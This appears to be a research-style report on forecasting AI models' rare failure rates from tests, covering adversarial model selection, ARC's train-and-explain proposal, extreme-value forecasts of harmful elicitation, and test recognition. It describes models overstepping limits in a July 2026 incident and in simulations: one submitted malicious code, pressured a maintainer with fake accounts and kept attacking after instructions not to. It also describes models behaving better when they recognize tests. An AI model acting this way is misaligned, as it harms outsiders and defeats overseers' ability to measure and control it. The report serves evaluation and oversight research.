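Even a correct prior is not enough if someone chooses the model to fool the overseer. Suppose that across a population of models, the base-10 logarithm of the failure rate is normally distributed with mean −5 and standard deviation 1. A test measures this logarithm with a random error whose standard deviation is also 1. The posterior mean for each model is then halfway between −5 and the test result, and the posterior standard deviation is about 0.7.

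A developer tests 100 models and releases the one with the lowest result, which is typically about −8.5. The overseer's posterior mean for this model is −6.8, and the true values for models released this way also average −6.8. Choosing by test result does not bias the estimate, because the posterior already takes the result into account.

Suppose the developer secretly knows the true failure rates and releases whichever of the 100 models has a failure rate that most exceeds its posterior estimate. The released model's failure rate will typically be about 60 times the estimate. With a million models, the factor is nearly 3,000. The overseer's method is still perfectly calibrated on average over the whole population, but the developer has picked one of the worst cases. A model that recognizes tests could cause a similar underestimate without the developer's involvement.

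Two kinds of guarantee hold however the network was chosen. The first is a proof about the network, although an adversary could choose a network for which no short proof is useful. The second is a Monte Carlo interval, which keeps its coverage if we draw the inputs at random after the weights are final. Sampling this way protects against a bad choice of model, but not against failures too rare to sample or inputs unlike those we tested.

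In the example, the overseer went wrong because the developer used information that the posterior didn't include. An overseer who knew the developer's rule could correct for it, at least on average. Similarly, the posterior in a linear solver was correct only if it took account of everything that influenced the choice of search directions.

### Recording structure as it forms

ARC's train-and-explain proposal would give the estimator much of this missing information. In ARC's formal version, a training algorithm T turns a random seed into the network's parameters θ. An explaining algorithm E receives the same seed and produces an explanation π, taking at most a constant factor longer than T. The estimator receives θ and π and must match the accuracy of sampling on average over seeds and contexts.

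In practice, E would follow the training run and add to the explanation π as training adds structure to θ. When a training step makes two units depend on each other, E should record the dependence. When the model learns a fact that could help it cause harm, E should add the same fact to π. If explaining takes as long as training, the total time doubles, which ARC calls a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe.

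Under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone could disguise a finished network so well that inspecting its weights would reveal no more than running it. ARC therefore thinks it is necessary to watch the network's training.

The accuracy target is still an average over random seeds. It would cover a training algorithm that searches for misleading weights, because E has access to the search, but not someone who runs the whole procedure many times and secretly keeps the seed with the worst estimate. To cover that case, we would have to treat the choice of seed as part of T.

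The estimator has to accept some of E's reports without checking them, such as a report that T kept the unluckiest of many random networks. ARC considered requiring explanations that the estimator can check, but the estimator would then need more time, by a factor equal to the number of bits in θ, because someone who can choose all those bits can arrange a coincidence of the same number of bits. For the 432-parameter network in AlgZoo, at 32 bits per parameter, the factor would be about 14,000. ARC doesn't expect to be able to allow this extra time in practice.

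ARC has tried this approach on networks with one very wide hidden layer, where the first layer of weights is random and gradient descent trains only the second. It doesn't expect cumulant propagation to work here, because the trained weights can make the high-order cumulants the largest. Instead, the explanation lists coefficients of a polynomial that approximates the network, and ARC believes E could learn these during training. The average output then depends on an infinite sum built from the coefficients. In 2025, ARC could approximate this sum by brute force if the hidden layer was enormous compared with the input, and was still looking for a faster method for other cases.

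### Testing the no-coincidence principle

Train-and-explain assumes that there is always an explanation to record. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) bases this assumption on Gowers's no-coincidence principle, which holds that every outrageous coincidence has a reason. By ARC's account, Gowers was asking why mathematicians sometimes believe that an unproved statement is probably true. An overseer also needs the reason to be short enough to write down and easy enough to check.

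ARC has turned this into a precise conjecture about random circuits, which Dunbar and Aaronson summarize. Each circuit has 3n input bits and 3n output bits and is reversible, so different inputs always give different outputs. The rare property is that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. For n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. Each has roughly a one in 1,024 chance of giving an output that also does, so we expect about a thousand such cases. The probability of there being none is less than one in 10⁴⁴⁰.

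The conjecture is that there is a fast verifier that accepts some short explanation for every circuit with the property, while for 99% of random circuits it accepts no explanation. The verifier may therefore accept explanations for some circuits that lack the property, so an accepted explanation is not necessarily a proof.

If the conjecture is true, circuits with this kind of rare behaviour always have structure that someone could point out. If it is false, circuits can behave very unusually without any checkable explanation. Dunbar and Aaronson argue that, in that case, we should expect to find such circuits in AI models.

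They propose a version for neural networks, since these are closer to the systems we care about. The conjecture needs random networks to behave like random functions, so they looked for activation functions that make outputs independent. Their version considers tanh networks with n inputs and n outputs, and the property that none of the 2ⁿ inputs of 1s and −1s gives an output whose components are all negative. They take no position on whether the conjecture is true.

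As written, this property doesn't seem rare enough. If the outputs are independent, each input gives an all-negative output with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so on average one of the 2ⁿ inputs does. About 37% of random networks would have no such input, and so would have the property. A verifier can't accept all of these and also reject 99% of random networks. Looking at only half of the output components would fix this, because we would then expect 2^(n/2) all-negative cases, and the probability of none would be tiny.

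The independence result is also limited because Dunbar and Aaronson rely on an approximation for wide networks and prove only that the dependence between outputs shrinks as a power of the width. Random reversible circuits of moderate size have exponentially small dependence, so a neural network might need exponential width to match them.

Whether or not these conjectures hold, ARC still has to turn structure into better estimates. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, Winer suggests that some form of compression may be the right way to describe structure. The game-playing network AlphaZero, for example, has a very short description, consisting of the rules of some board games, a learning algorithm and a random seed. But that description is nearly useless to an estimator, because recovering the network from it means repeating the whole training run. Winer therefore imagines a series of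 descriptions, each longer than the last but quicker to run.

Winer calls many of these ideas half-baked, blames the lack of examples, and admits that ARC doesn't yet fully understand even one non-trivial case. The smallest AlgZoo networks don't supply the missing example, because ARC's researchers explained them by hand, with no general method for turning structure into advice. Winer says that good toy examples would be a huge win and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

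*Returning to ARC*, a later post by Paul Christiano, who returned to ARC in 2026 as executive director, reports no such example. He describes ARC's plan as two bets. The first is that all computational phenomena have good explanations, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that explaining what gradient descent finds is not much harder than finding it, and he gives this less than even odds. As an example of what ARC can't yet do, he points out that GPT-5.6 solves simple random maths problems at a high rate, but nobody can predict that rate by analysing the network. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

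## A deployed model's rate of misbehavior, forecast from tests

Nobody can yet calculate a frontier model's failure rate from its weights, so developers estimate it from tests before release. Suppose a model passes all 10,000 tests drawn at random from the inputs it will receive in use. If its failure rate is p, the chance of passing them all is (1 − p)^10,000. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3 in 10,000, which is the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate. At that rate, the model would fail about 300,000 times in a billion uses.

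The limit requires no prior, but we need a prior on p to say how many failures to expect. The table shows what three priors imply after the same 10,000 clean tests.

| Prior on the failure rate p | 95% upper limit on p | Expected failures in a billion uses | Chance of no failures in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| All rates from 0 to 1 equally likely | 3 in 10,000 | 100,000 | 0.001% |
| All orders of magnitude from 10⁻¹² to 1 equally likely | 3 in 100,000 | 5,600 | 35% |
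| 50% on p = 0, the rest spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 0 | 10 | 99.99% |

The clean result is strong evidence against the first prior, under which it had a chance of only one in 10,000. It had a 65% chance under the second prior and a 50% chance under the third, so the tests provide little evidence for either of these over the other, though their expected numbers of failures differ by a factor of more than 500.

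Engineers who assess safety-critical software have the same problem, and some use conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only a few beliefs about p, then finds the worst conclusion that any prior consistent with those beliefs could give. Suppose an overseer states only a 90% probability that the model never fails on these inputs. The expected number of failures is highest if the other 10% is all assigned to a failure rate of about 1 in 10,000, which is low enough to make a clean test result plausible. The overseer should then expect up to 3,900 failures in the next billion uses.

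The chance of at least one failure has a different worst case.
If the whole 10% probability is on a failure rate of one in ten million, a system with that rate will almost certainly pass 10,000 tests and almost certainly fail at least once in a billion uses, so the chance of a failure stays at 10%, the same as before testing. Even a billion clean tests would lower the worst case only to 2.6%.

### Forecasts from the riskiest queries

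A pass-or-fail result discards information when a model's output is partly random. A query that the model refuses a thousand times may still have a one-in-a-million chance of getting a harmful answer. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) calls this chance the query's elicitation probability. If the harmful answer is one fixed sentence, we can calculate its probability in a single pass through the model, without sampling any answers. We can therefore measure how close the model came to failing on each of a thousand queries, even if it refused them all.

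The forecast has four steps:

1. Find the elicitation probability q of each query in a small test set.
2. Convert each q to a score, −ln(−ln q), which rises with q.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n to predict the highest q among n queries in deployment.

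The straight line comes from extreme-value theory. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values in a big sample follow one of three standard patterns, whatever the distribution of ordinary values. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern, which makes the line approximately straight far enough into the tail.

For example, suppose the riskiest 1% of queries have elicitation probabilities of at least 10⁻⁸, and the riskiest 0.1% have at least 10⁻⁶. Going from one query in 100 to one in 1,000 shrinks the exponent by a quarter, from 8 to 6. The method predicts that each further factor of ten will shrink it by another quarter, to 4.5 for one query in 10,000 and about 3.4 for one in 100,000. The riskiest of 100,000 queries should therefore elicit the harmful answer about once in 2,400 attempts.

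Some forecasts are very sensitive to the slope of this line. If the exponent shrank by 30% instead of 25% each time after 10⁻⁶, the share of queries that get the harmful answer more than half the time would be about 100 times larger.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used another model to write 100,000 queries for each substance, made forecasts from test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries, and compared the forecasts with the results on much larger sets. As a baseline, they fitted a normal distribution to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. The table converts their average errors, measured on a logarithmic scale, into the factors by which forecasts were typically off.

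| Forecast | Top-ten method | Normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 50× | 250× |
| Share of queries above a chosen probability | 6–7× | 2,000–11,000× |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer, from 1,000 test queries | 20× | 320× |

Forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to predict the result for 90,000. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the baseline. The lower rate is an advantage because underestimates give false reassurance.

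If the average error of a factor of 50 covers the same forecasts as the 72% that were within a factor of ten, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. Many of these misses probably involve probabilities too small to matter, because the average error in the probability itself was below 0.02. But Jones and colleagues give no uncertainty estimates, so a developer couldn't tell in advance which forecasts would miss. Based on the measured errors, an interval extending a factor of ten each way would contain the true value about 72% of the time. That figure would apply to similar queries, written for the same purpose and put to Claude models from 2024.

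The method also worked fairly well on a different kind of failure. Jones and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 100,000 system prompts (the standing instructions a developer writes for an application) and asked multiple-choice questions with one power-seeking or otherwise misaligned option. The cases that matter most are those in which no prompt in the test set made the misaligned option the more likely choice. In these cases, the forecast of that option's highest probability in the larger set was off by 0.14 on average.

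The choice of test queries adds a lot of noise. Jones and colleagues halved the error in their forecasts of how common risky queries are by averaging the forecasts over many random test sets, but a developer usually has only one. A rare trigger is a more serious problem. If one query in a million contains a phrase that makes the model misbehave, the ten highest scores among a thousand ordinary queries do not reveal it, just as samples of ordinary activations did not reveal a separate mechanism in the small language models.

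The simulated deployments were also at most a thousand times larger than the test sets. Forecasting a billion uses from a thousand tests means extending the line a thousand times further than that.

### Error bars on small test sets

For ordinary test scores, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, uses statistical theory and experimental design to show researchers how precisely a score answers their question. The usual error bar relies on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent results are approximately normal. If a model fails a share r of n tests, the 95% interval is

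$$r \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{r(1-r)}{n}}.$$

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, accept this formula for benchmarks with thousands of examples. For tests with fewer than a few hundred, they show that it usually makes the error bars far too small and recommend Bayesian and other alternatives.

For example, a model that fails 2% of the time makes no mistakes in 36% of 50-question tests. The formula then gives a zero-width interval at 0%, which excludes the true rate. As a result, the nominal 95% interval contains the true rate only 64% of the time. If we start with a prior that treats all failure rates between 0 and 1 as equally likely, a test with no mistakes gives a 95% interval from 0.05% to 7%. For this model, intervals computed this way contain the true rate 92% of the time.

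The approximation depends on the number of failures, so a larger test doesn't help if failures are proportionally rarer. For example, a million samples, each with a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe, would contain only one catastrophe on average.

Treating related tests as independent causes another kind of overconfidence. Suppose a developer writes 20 scenarios and makes 50 variants of each, and the model passes all 1,000 tests. If the tests were independent, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate would be 0.3%. If the variants of a scenario always pass or fail together, the developer has only 20 independent results, and the limit is 14%. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) therefore plans an evaluation's precision using both the number of problems and the number of sources they come from.

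### Checking forecasts after release

Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts on more queries from the same generator, not on a real deployment. Developers could run a better test by publishing forecasts before release and counting the failures afterward. They have published few, if any, such tests for misbehavior, so we don't know whether their forecasts are calibrated.

The closest comparison concerns product quality. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Offline Evals Alone?*, asks when Spotify's teams can rely on quick tests with sample prompts instead of trying a new version on a random group of users. They can do so only under strong assumptions that are hard to verify and can stop being true. Noise also makes it hard to measure how well the quick tests predict results with users. In Schultzberg's example, the tests explain 60% of the variation in those results, but a naive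 estimate gives 24%.

Rare failures are even harder to count. To check a forecast of one failure in a million to within about a third, a developer would need to find around ten failures, which means reviewing ten million outputs. A detector that wrongly flags one output in 10,000 would raise a thousand false alarms among them. The developer would also need forecasts for many models, because several kinds of failure in one model may share a cause.

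### Models that recognize tests

The limits above assume that test inputs and deployment inputs are exchangeable, meaning that swapping some of one for some of the other wouldn't change the probability of any pattern of results. A model that recognizes tests and behaves better on them breaks this assumption. Suppose a model recognizes 99% of our 10,000 tests and always behaves well when it does. Only the other 100 tests are evidence of how it behaves in use, so the upper limit on its failure rate rises from 0.03% to 3%. If the model recognizes every test, no number of clean results gives an upper limit.

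The assumption can also fail if a model misbehaves only when it is likely to succeed. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants, and found no confirmed cases. But UK AISI cautions that sophisticated models might attempt sabotage only when confident of success, which these tests might not catch.

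UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes what some models did outside a simulation in July 2026. Staff ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times across several models, with access to the open internet and some safety filters off. In ten runs (8%), an AI agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. The 95% interval is about 5% to 14%, but it applies only to repeats of this challenge with the same mix of models. In the most severe case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it.

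Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, then built 100 simulated challenges to see how common such attacks are. Each challenge gives the model a legitimate target and a summary of earlier failed attempts. The researchers recorded how often the model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and, when it didn't, the main reason it gave in its written reasoning.

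| Model | Attempted attacks | Main reason for not attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

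We can't read these percentages as rates for ordinary use, because the researchers designed the scenarios to resemble the incident. Even for similar scenarios, zero attacks in 100 independent challenges would leave an upper limit of 3% on the attack rate. We also can't interpret the two zeros the same way. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because an attack looked impractical, so it might attack more often where attacking is easier.

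Opus 5.5 mostly gave the right reason for not attacking, but it may have made no attacks because it recognized the test. Mythos 5's written reasoning mentioned the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs, but when asked afterwards what the exercise was for, the model identified an alignment test 45% of the time. The newer Anthropic models were much more aware of being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say with confidence whether the newer models attack less because they are better aligned or because they recognize the test.

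According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about which explanation is right. When Anthropic assessed similar incidents of its own, it found that biased reasoning had decreased across its production models over time, and suggested that updated training environments were the cause. Both explanations could be partly true. Under either one, the attack rate in the simulation would be low, so more runs of the same simulation wouldn't distinguish between them.

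Awareness of being tested can also make the estimate too high. In 89% of its runs, GPT-6 Astra's output described its tool results as fabricated. A model that treats its surroundings as fake may attack more readily than it would on the real internet, in which case 32% is too high. But during the July incident, Mythos 5's output had also described its real target as simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence even when the model's output describes everything as fake. Good behaviour from a model that has recognized the test is weaker evidence.

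A model's answers about a situation can differ from how it acts in that situation, so asking it directly is not a substitute for running it. Järviniemi and colleagues summarized the incident's transcript up to the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code, then added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With enough of these additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it resumed the task in a simulation with all 16, it continued the attack in every sample. When the researchers also explicitly instructed it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples (95% interval roughly 4% to 30%).

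### Looking inside for signs of recognition

An overseer could discard the runs in which a model's written reasoning mentions being tested and estimate the failure rate from the rest. But a model can recognize a test without mentioning it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a way to look for such cases with two language models. One turns the activations of the model under study into a short text, and the other is trained with it to reconstruct the activations accurately from that text. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the texts suggested that the model had sometimes recognized a test without mentioning it. The training doesn't directly reward true descriptions, so the researchers checked these findings with other methods.

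Researchers can also intervene on the activations. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a post by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describes an example from Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behavior on Anthropic's existing alignment tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. Researchers then edited the model's activations, subtracting a direction associated with recognizing tests, and the rate rose to about 8%. An error bar calculated only from the unedited model's results would not have accounted for this increase.

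However, the 8% is the rate for an altered model on the same artificial tests, not a forecast for deployment. It could be too low because the intervention only partly suppressed recognition, or too high because the intervention may have disturbed other behaviour.

The need for such tools is growing. Anthropic's interpretability team worries that outputs and written reasoning will reveal less as models do more of their thinking internally (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic already runs production monitors built on tools that translate activations into text, but the team doesn't yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

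We can estimate how reliable a tool would have to be to support a claim about a failure rate. Suppose an overseer starts with a 50% probability that a model recognizes all the tests and behaves well only on them. A tool detects 80% of such models and wrongly flags 10% of the others. If it finds nothing, the probability of recognition falls to 18%. Clean tests can't lower it further, because a model that recognizes tests would pass them too. The overseer must therefore allow an 18% probability that the tests are uninformative, so no number of them can give a useful 95% upper limit on the failure rate.

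To bring that 18% below 5%, the tool would have to detect more than 95% of models that recognize tests, with the same rate of false alarms. Measuring its detection rate would require many models known to recognize tests silently. Researchers could train some to do this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that their tool helped AI agents investigate a model that researchers had deliberately made misaligned. But a detection rate measured on deliberately trained models may not apply to a model that learned to recognize tests during ordinary training.
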